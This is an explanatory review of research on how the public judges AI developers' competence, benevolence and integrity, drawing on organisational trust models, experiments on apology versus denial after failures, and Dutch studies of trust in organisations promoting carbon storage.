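# How the public judges the competence and the benevolence of AI developers

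## Competence, benevolence and integrity as separate grounds for trust

Very few of the people affected by an AI developer's decisions can check its work. They cannot read its training code or attend its board meetings, so they judge it by what they can see from outside, such as its products, its public promises and news about its conduct. Researchers in management and psychology have studied this kind of judgment for decades, mostly between employees and managers or between strangers. They generally separate beliefs about another party's abilities from beliefs about its intentions.

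Suppose a developer releases a new model and promises that it is safe. The developer might mean every word and still lose control of the system, because nobody on its staff understood the model well enough. Or its engineers might find a dangerous flaw before the release, report it, and watch the management ship the model anyway because a delay would cost too much revenue. The people on the receiving end may not care which it was. Anyone trying to prevent the next case has to care, because the remedies differ. Better engineering helps with the loss of control: more testing, better methods, perhaps no release until the methods exist. It does little about the flaw that the management already knew of. There the remedy is to change what the company gains by shipping, or to give somebody outside it the power to stop a release. (The two failures can run together. A company that starves its safety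 team of money will make more honest mistakes, and those mistakes go back to a choice about profit.)

Between May and July 2023, the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults about both the benevolence and the competence of AI developers. It found that 23% trusted AI companies to put safety over profits, and 27% trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of current and future versions. These figures are now old, and because they are so similar, they don't show whether people judged benevolence and competence separately or expressed the same general dislike in both answers.

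### What trust is and what it rests on

*Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) points out that most definitions of trust in AI research go back to one of two papers. The older one, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), is about workplaces. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party.

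If a regulator could inspect every model and punish every lapse, people might willingly go along with an AI developer without trusting it, because they would risk little. Mayer and colleagues call this cooperation and distinguish it from trust. Outside control can therefore partly replace trust in a developer, but that does not mean the developer has earned trust. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no employee will take a risk on such a boss. A developer that always took the most profitable option would be predictable in the same way.

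On this account, trust depends partly on how readily a person trusts others in general. The rest depends on perceived trustworthiness, meaning what that person believes about the other party's competence, benevolence and integrity.

Competence, which Mayer and colleagues call ability, is the set of skills that lets a party get results in a particular domain. Their example is an employee whom colleagues trust with technical analysis but not with meeting an important customer. An AI developer could likewise be superb at training large models but poor at making them safe or keeping intruders off its servers, so calling it competent means little without naming the domain.

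Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes that the other party wants to do them good, aside from any profit motive. The standard example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without obligation or reward.

Integrity is the truster's perception that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. A company that consistently pursued profit at all costs would be keeping to a principle, but people who reject that principle would not credit the company with integrity.

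Many studies measure benevolence and integrity only in combination, as good intent, but a developer can have one without the other. A developer with no particular concern for the public might still publish every test result it had promised to publish, while one that sincerely cares might hide an alarming result to avoid causing panic.

Mayer and colleagues argue that the three grounds are related but can vary independently, and that a serious lack of any one can undermine trust. They also propose, but do not show, that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the truster has only third-party reports and a little observation to go on, and that benevolence matters more as the two sides deal with each other. If this holds for companies, integrity would matter most for most of the public's trust in AI developers, because most people never get beyond that early stage with one.

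Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, tested the model they had published with Schoorman four years earlier. They surveyed production staff at a small plastics manufacturer in the American Midwest three times over 14 months. Between the second and third surveys, management replaced a performance review system that employees had thought inaccurate. Trust in top management rose among employees who had been reviewed under the new system, compared with those who had not yet been. The answers fitted best when the analysis treated trust, competence, benevolence and integrity as four distinct things. Employees' opinion of the review system affected their trust only through the last three.

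Mayer and Davis's study is decent evidence that the three grounds are separable. Oddly, trust rose significantly, but none of the grounds did by itself. Mayer and Davis conclude that people combine the grounds differently depending on the person and the situation. The study also covered only one firm of a few hundred people, where workers sometimes met the bosses.

In this theory, people can trust a company only if they can identify it as a trustee and see it as acting by its own will. Mayer and Davis argue that employees of a large organisation often cannot tell which level of management made a decision, so they come to trust or distrust the organisation itself, separately from the people at the top. Their argument is about employees, but it seems reasonable to extend it to the public's trust in an AI developer, since the public is even further removed from the company's management.

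### Warmth and competence

Psychologists who study first impressions arrived at a similar division. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argued in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007) that people who meet a stranger have to work out whether the stranger means them good or ill, and whether the stranger is able to act on that intention. They call the perceived intention "warmth" and the perceived ability "competence". People seem to judge warmth first and give it more weight. In one study they review, of 200 words for personal traits, the two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation in how favourable people's overall evaluations were, and warmth had the larger weight (0.58 against 0.42). Marketing researchers have since extended the scheme from people and social groups to brands, as *On Brand Stereotyping* describes.

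Competence means nearly the same in both schemes, but Mayer and colleagues tie it to a specific domain, while Fiske and colleagues treat it more as a general trait. Warmth includes benevolence, but it is a disposition towards people in general, whereas benevolence is goodwill towards the truster in particular.

Fiske and colleagues place sincerity, trustworthiness and morality under warmth, along with friendliness, so integrity has no separate dimension in their model. The questionnaires also combine these traits. The warmth scale in *The Effects of Occupational Status and Sex-Typed Jobs*, which is built from similar earlier scales, averages ratings of "friendly", "warm", "good-natured", "trustworthy" and "sincere". A company with a charming chief executive and a record of broken promises and a curt company that always kept its word could both get middling scores on such a scale.

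Combining friendliness and honesty in a single measure probably hides a difference between them. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin, in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, asked more than 900 people to rate individuals they knew on 18 traits. Two underlying factors described the ratings poorly, while three did much better: morality (honest, fair, principled), sociability (friendly, playful, extroverted) and competence. In the first of their two samples, morality correlated more strongly with competence (0.53 on average) than with sociability (0.30). Morality in this sense isn't identical to integrity, but it is much closer to it than warmth is. An AI company's friendly public image is therefore weak evidence about whether the company tells the truth.

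### Trusting the system and trusting its maker

The wording of questionnaires shows what researchers mean by each ground and whom or what they are asking about. Mayer and Davis asked employees about top management. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) has items on the same three grounds, but they concern an AI assistant that analyses Reddit posts.

| Ground | About the people in charge (Mayer and Davis) | About an AI system (*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*) |
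|---|---|---|
| Competence | "Top management is very capable of performing its job." | "This AI assistant has good knowledge about the content it is analyzing." |
| Benevolence | "Top management is very concerned about my welfare." | "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind." |
| Integrity | "Sound principles seem to guide top management's behavior." | "This AI assistant is honest." |

Mayer and Davis measured trust itself with other items. For example, they asked employees whether they would give top management a task that was critical to them, even if they could not monitor it.

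The competence items carry over easily from managers to software. A user can test whether an assistant summarises a post correctly without having any opinion of the company behind it. The benevolence item is harder to apply because it is unclear whose interest in the user it refers to. Engineers who study automation encountered this problem early. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes an older adaptation of the three grounds to machines, in which ability becomes performance (what the automation does), integrity becomes process (how it operates) and benevolence becomes purpose (why somebody developed it). That purpose belongs to the developer, so a question about a system's good intentions tends to become a question about its maker, whether or not the respondent notices. Liao and Sundar restrict their own model to trust in the AI models underlying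 a system and treat trust in the company as separate.

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions, instructs a language model to count as trust any belief in the reliability, competence or integrity of generative AI technologies or the companies responsible for them, so its measure combines trust in the technology with trust in the company. *Conditional Values* (2026) argues, by contrast, that trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in regulators are not interchangeable. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 survey mentioned above to measure trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies separately. Americans with more trust in government tended to favour regulating AI, while those with more trust in the companies or the technologies were less inclined to support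 restrictions.

Trust in AI developers and trust in AI influence each other. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) discusses a cross-national survey by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which the strongest predictor of trust in AI was confidence in the organisations developing it, together with a belief that regulation was adequate. General trust in institutions does not necessarily extend to AI. Danes trust their public institutions highly but are more guarded about AI.

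Whether people use an AI system is a poor guide to either kind of trust. Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds. The users considered Merlin trustworthy, but they still checked its answers, accepted only some of them, and would not have adopted the app in some high-stakes situations. Similarly, people can use a chatbot every day and still think badly of the company that sells it.

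### Costly signals and cheap talk

Outsiders cannot observe a developer's competence or intent directly, so they have to infer both from what it says and does. Economists call a statement cheap talk when it is free to make and does not bind the speaker, as with "Safety is our first priority." Developers have the same reason to say this whether or not they mean it, so hearing it should barely change anyone's opinion. Cheap talk can inform when speaker and listener want the same outcome, but the public does not know whether the developer wants what it wants. Mayer and colleagues cite research from the 1950s in which a speaker with something to gain by lying came across as less trustworthy.

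A costly signal is an act that is informative because a party without the quality in question would lose too much by imitating it. The signal depends on that party losing more than one that has the quality. For example, if a developer gives outside auditors the power to block a release, it loses some time if it intended to fix serious flaws anyway, but may lose the product if it intended to ship regardless. With invented numbers, if being trusted is worth 5 to either developer, and the arrangement means a loss of 2 for the careful one and 8 for the careless one, only the careful developer gains by accepting. Acceptance is therefore evidence that a developer is careful. Spending a lot of money is not by itself evidence of this, because a rich company can pay for advertising, or for a research institute with a reassuring name, whatever its intentions.

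Fiske and colleagues report that people treat skilled behaviour as hard to fake, and so as good evidence of ability, but think anyone can act kindly when it benefits them. A developer can therefore show competence at building models by releasing one that works. Good intent is harder to show, and usually requires giving something up. Even then, a sacrifice is evidence only of the quality that it makes hard to fake. For example, turning down a lucrative contract may be evidence of a company's principles without showing whether its safety methods work.

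Liao and Sundar apply similar reasoning to product design. They recommend that the industry adopt "expensive" cues of trustworthiness, which require some sacrifice from whoever displays them, as a defence against companies that would deceive users. By this standard, a voluntary pledge is a weak signal if the company can later drop it with few consequences. In July 2026, Axios reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The finding is relevant to how reliable such pledges are, but it does not establish motive. A company might drop a commitment because keeping it was unprofitable or because it had turned out to be technically unworkable.

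### When is more competence good news?

A small formula with invented numbers illustrates how the two judgments are related.

Let c be the developer's competence, as the probability that it achieves what it sets out to do. Let b be the probability that its aims match the public's. If it succeeds and the aims match, the public gains 1. If it succeeds and they don't, the public loses 1. So success is worth b − (1 − b), or 2b − 1, on average. If the developer fails, there is an accident, which costs the public h. The expected effect on the public is then

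E = c(2b − 1) − (1 − c)h

Each unit of added competence changes E by 2b − 1 + h, which is positive only if b > (1 − h)/2. With h = 0.2, the threshold for b is 0.4.

| Chance that aims match (b) | E at c = 0.5 | E at c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.38 |

Someone who puts b at 0.7 should welcome a more capable developer, while someone who puts it at 0.3 should be alarmed by one. In the less obvious case in the middle row, extra competence reduces expected harm by preventing accidents, but no amount of it makes the developer good for the public.

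The threshold also depends on h. If an accident would be as bad as a developer succeeding at harmful aims (h = 1), the threshold falls to zero, and competence is welcome from a developer with almost any motives. Two people who agree about a company's character can therefore disagree about whether its technical progress is good, because one of them thinks accidents would do more harm. Intent also matters more as competence grows. Raising b from 0.3 to 0.7 improves E by 0.40 when c is 0.5, and by 0.72 when c is 0.9.

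People sometimes seem to reason this way, judging by research by Landy and colleagues, who studied opinions of individuals rather than companies. In one experiment, 113 students learned that a person was immoral and then said whether they would prefer that person to be competent or incompetent. They preferred incompetent, as the formula would predict for a low b. But when other participants rated their overall impression, competence still helped immoral people somewhat. When short stories conveyed the person's character, competence had a standardised effect of 1.63 on impressions of moral people and only 0.14 on impressions of immoral ones. A survey that asks for a general opinion of an AI company may therefore pick up some admiration for its skill, even from people who would prefer it to be less skilled.

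The formula treats c and b as independent estimates, but *Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2019) reports six studies showing that people use information about someone's morals when they judge that person's competence. A general impression can raise or lower both judgments together (the halo effect), and in some comparisons one judgment rises as the other falls (the compensation effect). The formula also has a single c, although a developer could get better at making models powerful without getting better at making them safe. It counts harm only by its size, although people may blame a company more for dishonesty than for error. It leaves out regulators, who could limit the damage when b is low, and integrity, which affects how far outsiders can rely on the developer's own account when they estimate c and b.

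## An experiment on apology and denial after two kinds of failure

Researchers can test whether people judge dishonesty more harshly than error by keeping the harm the same and changing only the reason for it. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, did this with a staged job interview. They also wanted to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Some had found that an apology wins back cooperation better than a denial. Others had found the reverse, including one in which a politician accused of misconduct in a mock debate got more votes by denying it than by apologising. Kim and colleagues suspected that the better reply depends on whether the charge concerns competence or integrity.

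### The interview

Participants played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a video in which a recruiter tells the applicant, Ballou, that her former employer's references say she filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In half the versions, the references say she did it because she didn't know the tax codes well enough, and in the other half they say she did it on purpose. The recruiter has no evidence beyond this hearsay. Ballou then either takes responsibility, apologises and says it won't happen again, or denies the charge and blames office politics at her old firm. The four versions were otherwise identical. Each of the 200 participants, all undergraduate or graduate students on business courses, saw one version, chosen at random.

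They then rated Ballou on seven-point scales. The competence and integrity items came from Mayer and Davis's questionnaire, reworded to ask about Ballou instead of top management. Participants also said whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her. The first two columns of figures below come from a pilot study in which 71 other students rated her just before and just after the accusation, without hearing her reply.

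| Rating (1 to 7) | Before accusation | After accusation | After apology | After denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity, if she didn't know the rules | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Integrity, if she did it on purpose | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Competence, if she didn't know the rules | 5.64 | 2.68 | 4.56 | 4.46 |
| Competence, if she did it on purpose | 5.57 | 3.68 | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| Would hire, if she didn't know the rules | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
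| Would hire, if she did it on purpose | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

When the charge was ignorance, participants rated Ballou's integrity about 0.9 standard deviations higher if she apologised than if she denied it. When the charge was deliberate misfiling, they rated it about 1.3 standard deviations higher if she denied it. The same reversal appeared more weakly for hiring and for the responsibility participants would give her. The standardised coefficient for the interaction between type of failure and type of reply was 0.44 for perceived integrity, 0.20 for hiring and 0.14 for responsibility. The interaction was not significant for a general measure of willingness to take a risk on her.

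The accusation alone lowered Ballou's ratings a lot. Students who heard only that she was ignorant also marked down her integrity, and those who heard only that she had cheated also marked down her competence. Kim and colleagues suggest this happened because the tape stopped at the accusation, leaving viewers to wonder what else might come out. In the main study, when Ballou was accused of cheating, her competence rating was back at its starting level whichever reply she gave.

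Perceived integrity had twice the weight of perceived competence in the hiring decision (0.56 against 0.28) when both were included in the same analysis. Perceived integrity also accounted statistically for the effect of her reply on hiring.

### Why one fraud outweighs one blunder

Kim and colleagues base their explanation on Reeder and Brewer (1979), who argued that people have unspoken assumptions about what a given sort of person is able to do. People assume that a skilled accountant can produce good work, or bad work when tired or unmotivated, but that an unskilled one can produce only bad work. A single excellent performance therefore rules out lack of skill, while a single poor one rules out very little. The reverse is true of honesty, because people assume that an honest person won't cheat in any situation, while a dishonest one may cheat when it pays and behave well when somebody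 is watching. One fraud therefore rules out honesty, but either sort of person might file an honest tax return.

Skowronski and Carlston (1987) argued more generally that an act is informative to the extent that it distinguishes one kind of person from another. They found that people gave more weight to bad acts when judging honesty and to good performances when judging intelligence.

For illustration, suppose an honest accountant files a false return 1% of the time and a dishonest one 30% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking an accountant is equally likely to be either should be about 97% sure the accountant is dishonest after seeing one false return, but only 59% sure the accountant is honest after seeing one correct return. Now suppose a skilled accountant solves a very hard problem 30% of the time and an unskilled one 1% of the time. From the same starting point, one success makes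 it 97% likely that the accountant is skilled, while one failure makes it only 59% likely that the accountant is unskilled.

This depends on the problem being hard. If a skilled accountant gets a routine task right 99% of the time and an unskilled one 70% of the time, a single failure is strong evidence that an accountant is unskilled. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that fails to foresee a new kind of model behaviour should lose less of its reputation for competence than one that leaves customer records on an open server.

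A person who apologises admits responsibility and promises to do better, while a person who denies the failure avoids the admission but gives up the promise. After a failure of competence, the admission does little damage because capable people make mistakes, and the promise helps because a later success would be convincing. After a failure of integrity, the admission is close to conclusive, and the promise has almost no effect because later good behaviour would prove little.

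The ratings support part of this. Confessing to ignorance lowered Ballou's perceived competence by about 1.1 points from the pilot group's starting ratings, while confessing to deliberate misfiling lowered her perceived integrity by about 2.4 points. But the theory also implies that an apology for ignorance should restore faith in her competence better than a denial would, and it did not (4.56 against 4.46). The apology improved her perceived integrity instead. Perhaps people simply think well of somebody who admits a mistake. This explanation is simpler than Kim and colleagues' and fits this part of the results better.

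### When the truth comes out

In the first study, participants never learned whether Ballou had done it, so by apologizing she confirmed what had been only hearsay. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 444 students. Before giving their ratings, the students read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found her either guilty or innocent.

| Charge and ruling | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Would hire after apology | Would hire after denial |
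|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| On purpose, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Ignorance, innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| On purpose, innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the pattern from the first study holds even when people know the truth. It does hold when the results for the guilty and the innocent are averaged, but among the guilty alone, denial was never clearly better than apology. Denial made no real difference to the perceived integrity of a deliberate offender, which was already near the bottom of the scale, and it lowered her hiring score by 1.25 points.

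Kim and colleagues warn that people hardly punish a false denial of an integrity failure, which gives the guilty a reason to lie. That is right for perceived integrity and for most of their other measures, but hiring is a large exception. A rough calculation shows how much it matters. In the first study, denying deliberate misconduct gained Ballou 0.88 points on hiring compared with apologising. If exposure costs her 1.25 points, a guilty applicant who cares only about being hired does better by denying as long as the chance of exposure is below about 41%. (This combines two separate samples, so the exact figure shouldn't be taken seriously.)

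Denial had its worst result with the milder charge, an error of ignorance. When Ballou falsely denied it, students rated her integrity 2.62, practically the same as when she confessed to deliberate misfiling. The ruling's wording may have contributed, since it used the word "malfeasance" for both charges. But students who had heard her apologise for her ignorance read the same ruling and rated her integrity 4.60.

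### Sharing the blame, or saying nothing

In *When More Blame is Better than Less*, Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006) had 189 students judge an accountant who had misfiled a return and who apologised either by taking all the blame herself or by placing some of it on outside causes. Taking all the blame worked better after a failure of competence, but citing outside causes worked better after a failure of integrity, even though people are less likely to believe such an excuse then. The researchers suggest that a proven lack of integrity does so much harm that even a doubtful excuse is worth making.

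*To justify or excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 samples, reports broadly similar results. An excuse plays down the speaker's responsibility ("we didn't know"), while a justification accepts responsibility and defends the decision ("we knew, and it was the right call"). Excuses were more effective than justifications, but the studies mainly measured how fair people thought their treatment was and how they reacted to it, rather than trust.

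Companies in trouble often decline to comment, sometimes on legal advice. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested this response by adding a version of the interview in which Ballou would neither confirm nor deny the charge. Among 102 graduate students, this reply generally did worse than the best available one, but it did better than confessing to deliberate misconduct, at least for perceived integrity (3.57 against 2.22).

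### From an applicant to a company

Ferrin and colleagues ran a second study in a setting closer to a corporation than a job interview is, with 241 business students in Singapore and an invented chief executive of a medium-sized technology company. In staged television news clips, the chief executive asks employees to accept a 10% pay cut and promises to give up preferred stock worth about the same share of his own pay. A newspaper article then reports that he received the stock after all, because his contract made it impossible to cancel the stock. Half the students read that he knew this when he made the promise, and the other half read that he did not.

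| Perceived integrity of the chief executive (1 to 7) | Apology | Denial | No comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| He didn't know | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| He knew | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |

The reversal appeared again, but the advantage of denial after an integrity failure was only 0.44 standard deviations, compared with about 2.0 in the interview study. The two studies differed in country, medium and kind of accused, so the reason for the smaller advantage is unclear. What the accused had known mattered more than his reply, since the average gap between the two rows is about 1.6 points, while the largest difference between replies within a row is 1.1.

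*Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) reports an experiment in which 282 students in Sweden read newspaper articles about an invented energy firm whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials on company instructions. The evidence was either weak or fairly strong, in the latter case with hidden-camera footage of an official taking the money. The firm got higher integrity ratings when it denied everything than when it apologized, both when the evidence was weak (3.59 to 2.44) and when it was strong (3.16 to 2.43). Fuoli and colleagues had expected denial to work only against weak evidence. Denial also led to higher ratings of the firm's ability and more willingness to trust it when the evidence was weak, but did neither better nor worse than apology on these measures when the evidence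 was strong.

This experiment is unusual in measuring benevolence separately. Denial raised benevolence ratings by only about 0.3 points, and the statistical model explained less than 3% of the variation in them, so the reply seems to have had little effect on whether people thought the firm cared about them. Students also rated the "strong" evidence at only 4.84 out of 7, so the denial could still have seemed true. They gave their opinions within minutes, and Fuoli and colleagues stress that their results do not cover the long run, when other researchers expect openness to benefit firms.

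Specialists in crisis communication have mostly found that companies do better to apologise. Fuoli and colleagues point out that most of those studies concern accidents such as plane crashes and faulty products. If people treat an accident as a failure of competence, the findings agree with those of Kim and colleagues. *An Empirical Examination Of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six approaches that organisations use after both kinds of failure and found apology and denial the most effective.

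In the closest experiments on AI, the offender is a robot or a chatbot. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot departed from a person's directions during a navigation task and then gave a reason. Blaming outside factors repaired trust best and citing a failure of integrity repaired it least, which is consistent with the 2006 experiment. But results on robots are mixed overall, according to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), and they may not apply to developers, who, unlike robots, have profits to protect.

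### A mistake or a choice

Suppose an AI model gives users dangerous instructions, and a tester had reported the problem before release. The developer might say that the report never reached the people who approved the release, or that they read it and judged the risk acceptable. On the evidence above, the developer will keep far more trust if the public believes it made a mistake. In that case, it should apologise and take the whole blame. If the public believes it made a choice, an apology will do little for its perceived integrity in the short term, and a denial or an explanation that blames an outside cause will do more.

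A developer could also share the blame with an unusual candidate, its own model. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company as possible culprits. It is a separate question whether the public would let a company blame a model it built.

The developer gains by saying "mistake" whether or not it is true, so the word alone is not credible evidence. In the newspaper article used in the Singapore study, the chief executive's critics and defenders agreed on what kind of failure it would be. In a real dispute, they often disagree about this. Dated records of what the tests found and who read the results would be better evidence than the tone of a statement.

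Exposure is also more likely for a company than for a lone accountant, because many employees may have seen the tester's report. None of these experiments included someone who apologised for a mistake and then turned out to have acted deliberately. The nearest case is Ballou's false denial of ignorance, which made her seem as dishonest as someone who had confessed to cheating.

Even a believable mistake damages the developer's reputation for competence somewhat. That may matter little for an accountant with one bad tax return, but it matters more for a company whose critics fear accidents above all, because "we didn't know" confirms what worries them. The excuse also becomes less effective with repeated use. With the invented figures for the hard problem, one failure shifts the odds towards "unskilled" by a factor of only 1.4, but five independent failures shift them by nearly six. *WSM-Aware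 HRI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in research on robots. Apologies, explanations and promises become less able to restore perceived ability and integrity as violations accumulate, and a broken promise reduces trust more than a failure after a simpler reply. A developer therefore takes a risk if it apologises for a mistake and promises that it won't happen again before it knows how to prevent it.

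## Dutch experiments on trust in organisations that promote carbon storage

The apology experiments measured what people thought of the accused, but an AI developer also needs people to accept a technology that most of them cannot assess. Psychologists at Leiden University studied a similar problem in the 2000s with carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide at power plants and pumps it into underground sites such as empty gas fields. The Dutch public knew little about the technology, and some of the companies promoting it stood to gain.

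The research was part of a national programme on carbon storage whose participants included oil, gas and electricity companies and environmental groups. The Dutch government and the programme's partners paid for it, so some of the funders had an interest in learning how to win acceptance.

### The causal chain account

In 2000 the risk researcher Michael Siegrist reported that people who trusted the organisations responsible for gene technology thought it had larger benefits and smaller risks, and accepted it more. Other researchers used the name "causal chain account of trust" for the idea that trust in an organisation changes how people judge a technology's risks and benefits, and that those judgments determine whether they accept it. But Siegrist's data were correlational, so people who already liked gene technology may have trusted the organisations for that reason.

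Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2009) tested the chain in two experiments on Leiden students, reported in *Competence-Based and Integrity-Based Trust as Predictors of Acceptance of Carbon Dioxide Capture*. Terwel's doctoral thesis, *Origins and consequences of public trust* (2009), gives a fuller account.

In the competence experiment, 73 students read about "Organisation A", supposedly a real body whose name had to stay secret. Half read that it had plenty of knowledge and experience of carbon dioxide and that its information was often accurate. The other half read that its knowledge and experience were limited and that its information was "not always accurate". Some students were also told that the organisation was for carbon storage, and others that it was against it. All of them then saw the same two benefits and two risks, supposedly named by the organisation. One benefit was that storage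 would help against climate change, and one risk was that it would come at the expense of more sustainable solutions. The students rated the size and importance of each benefit and risk, and said how far they would support the technology.

The integrity experiment, with 75 students, had the same design, but the text described Organisation A as "rather honest" or "rather dishonest". It also said that a Board of Journalism had just named Organisation A one of the most (or least) reliable organisations, and that the organisation's information had hardly ever (or often) been misleading. Terwel's definition of integrity includes concern for the public interest, but this text is almost all about honesty and openness. The experiment therefore tested integrity in the narrow sense and provides little evidence about benevolence.

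Describing an organisation as more or less competent, or as honest or dishonest, changed general trust a lot. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 5.24 for the competent organisation and 3.52 for the less competent one, and 5.11 for the honest organisation and 3.05 for the dishonest one.

| Acceptance of carbon storage (1 to 7) | Organisation in favour | Organisation against |
|---|---|---|
| More competent | 4.71 | 3.28 |
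| Less competent | 4.25 | 4.60 |
| Honest | 4.78 | 4.11 |
| Dishonest | 3.59 | 4.72 |

Students followed the competent organisation's position on carbon storage and ignored the less competent one's. They went against the dishonest organisation, accepting carbon storage 1.13 points less when it supported the technology than when it opposed it. The organisation's position interacted significantly with its competence in one experiment (F = 21.18, p < 0.001) and with its integrity in the other (F = 9.56, p < 0.01).

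Terwel and colleagues had predicted this from the asymmetry that Reeder and Brewer described, in which people give more weight to good evidence when judging competence and to bad evidence when judging honesty. They conclude that people take notice of an organisation's position when its competence is high or its integrity is low. High integrity may matter too, since students also leaned towards the honest organisation's position by 0.67 points, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). With fewer than 20 students in each group, the true difference could lie roughly anywhere between −0.1 and 1.5, so it could be as large as the effect for the competent organisation.

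The pattern in the table also has a simpler explanation, which requires no special asymmetry in how people weigh evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad for the public. A competent, honest organisation endorses 80% of good technologies and 20% of bad ones, so its endorsement raises the chance that this one is good to 80%. An ignorant organisation endorses half of each, so its endorsement leaves the chance at 50%. A dishonest organisation endorses whatever makes it money. If that includes 30% of good technologies and 60% of bad ones, its endorsement lowers the chance to 33%.

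### Where the chain held

In the competence experiment, the organisation's position affected how students rated both risks and benefits, as the causal chain account requires. When the organisation was competent, students rated the benefits at 5.56 if it was in favour and 4.15 if it was against, and the risks at 4.22 and 5.12 respectively. When it was less competent, its position made no significant difference to either rating.

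Perceived benefits strongly predicted acceptance (standardised coefficient 0.64), but perceived risks did not (−0.09). Once the analysis included perceived benefits, the joint effect of competence and position on acceptance was no longer significant.

Perceived risks and benefits did not explain why students turned against the dishonest organisation's position. Students thought the risks somewhat larger when the organisation was in favour, whether it was honest or not (4.87 versus 4.36), and the effect on benefits was only marginal. Terwel and colleagues suggest that distrust of a dishonest organisation works through emotion, so that people reject what it wants and afterwards play down the benefits to justify themselves. An analysis that treated acceptance as the cause and perceived benefits as the effect supported this. But they thought of the explanation after seeing the results, and they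 report no such reverse analysis for competence. The students gave all their ratings in one questionnaire, so it is impossible to tell from the statistics which judgment came first.

*The role of trust in the affective evaluation of novel risks* (2009) offers some separate support for the idea that people sometimes form attitudes with less calculation. People's attitudes to carbon storage nearby seemed to depend only on their feelings and their trust, but they also considered its benefits when the question was about carbon storage in general.

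The two kinds of trust had different effects in these experiments, but the difference may be smaller than Terwel and colleagues suggest. They checked only whether general trust had changed, not whether students who read that the organisation was dishonest also came to think it incompetent, so a halo effect could have contributed to either result.

### Varying both at once

AI developers nearly always favour their own technology, so the results most relevant to them are for organisations that favoured carbon storage. For these organisations, honesty raised acceptance by 1.19 points and competence by only 0.46. The comparison is rough because the text about dishonesty was longer and harsher than the text about limited knowledge.

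Liu, Bouman and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of competence- and integrity-based trust on public acceptability of renewable energy*, varied competence and integrity in a single experiment. They asked 252 people in China and 188 in the Netherlands to imagine that an energy company was planning a wind farm in their area. The company had either long experience or little, and it was either honest, open and attentive to residents' interests or the opposite. "Integrity" here therefore covers intent as a whole.

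Among the Dutch, good intent raised the acceptability of the wind farm by 0.58 points on a scale from −3 to 3, and competence made no difference. In China both mattered, but competence helped mainly when intent was bad, adding 1.23 points compared with a non-significant 0.42 when intent was good. *The role of trust in public acceptability of energy projects* (Liu, Vrieling and colleagues, 2022) and *Trusting the minister or trusting the mayor?* (Palomo-Vélez, Perlaviciute and colleagues, 2024) report Dutch surveys about natural gas, in which views were also more closely related to integrity than to competence.

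The Chinese result is the reverse of the formula in the first section, in which competence is worth more in a developer with good aims. It also differs from the result of Landy and colleagues, who found that competence did little to improve impressions of immoral people. A dishonest wind company might cheat the residents, but being good at building turbines hardly makes it more dangerous, which is perhaps why its competence is reassuring. If people fear what an AI developer with bad aims could do with a powerful model, its competence should reassure them less.

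Liu and colleagues suggest that the Dutch may take an energy company's competence for granted, while people in China remember problems with big projects such as the Three Gorges Dam. By that reasoning, competence should matter more for AI than for Dutch wind farms, since few Americans in the 2023 survey trusted AI's creators to keep control of it.

### Reasons that do not fit the speaker

Terwel's thesis also reports three studies on the motives people attribute to an organisation, a subject closer to benevolence. In the first, 264 Dutch people each answered an online questionnaire about one of six real organisations involved in carbon storage, three from industry and three environmental groups. They trusted the environmental groups more (5.02 against 4.27 out of 7) but thought them no more competent (4.67 against 4.65). They believed the environmental groups acted mainly in the public interest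 and industry mainly in its own, and this difference accounted statistically for the gap in trust.

At least in this case, people's lower trust in industry did not come from doubts about its competence. However, the respondents had answered advertisements, and about three quarters were women. The study also cannot show that competence is unimportant, because the two groups of organisations hardly differed in it.

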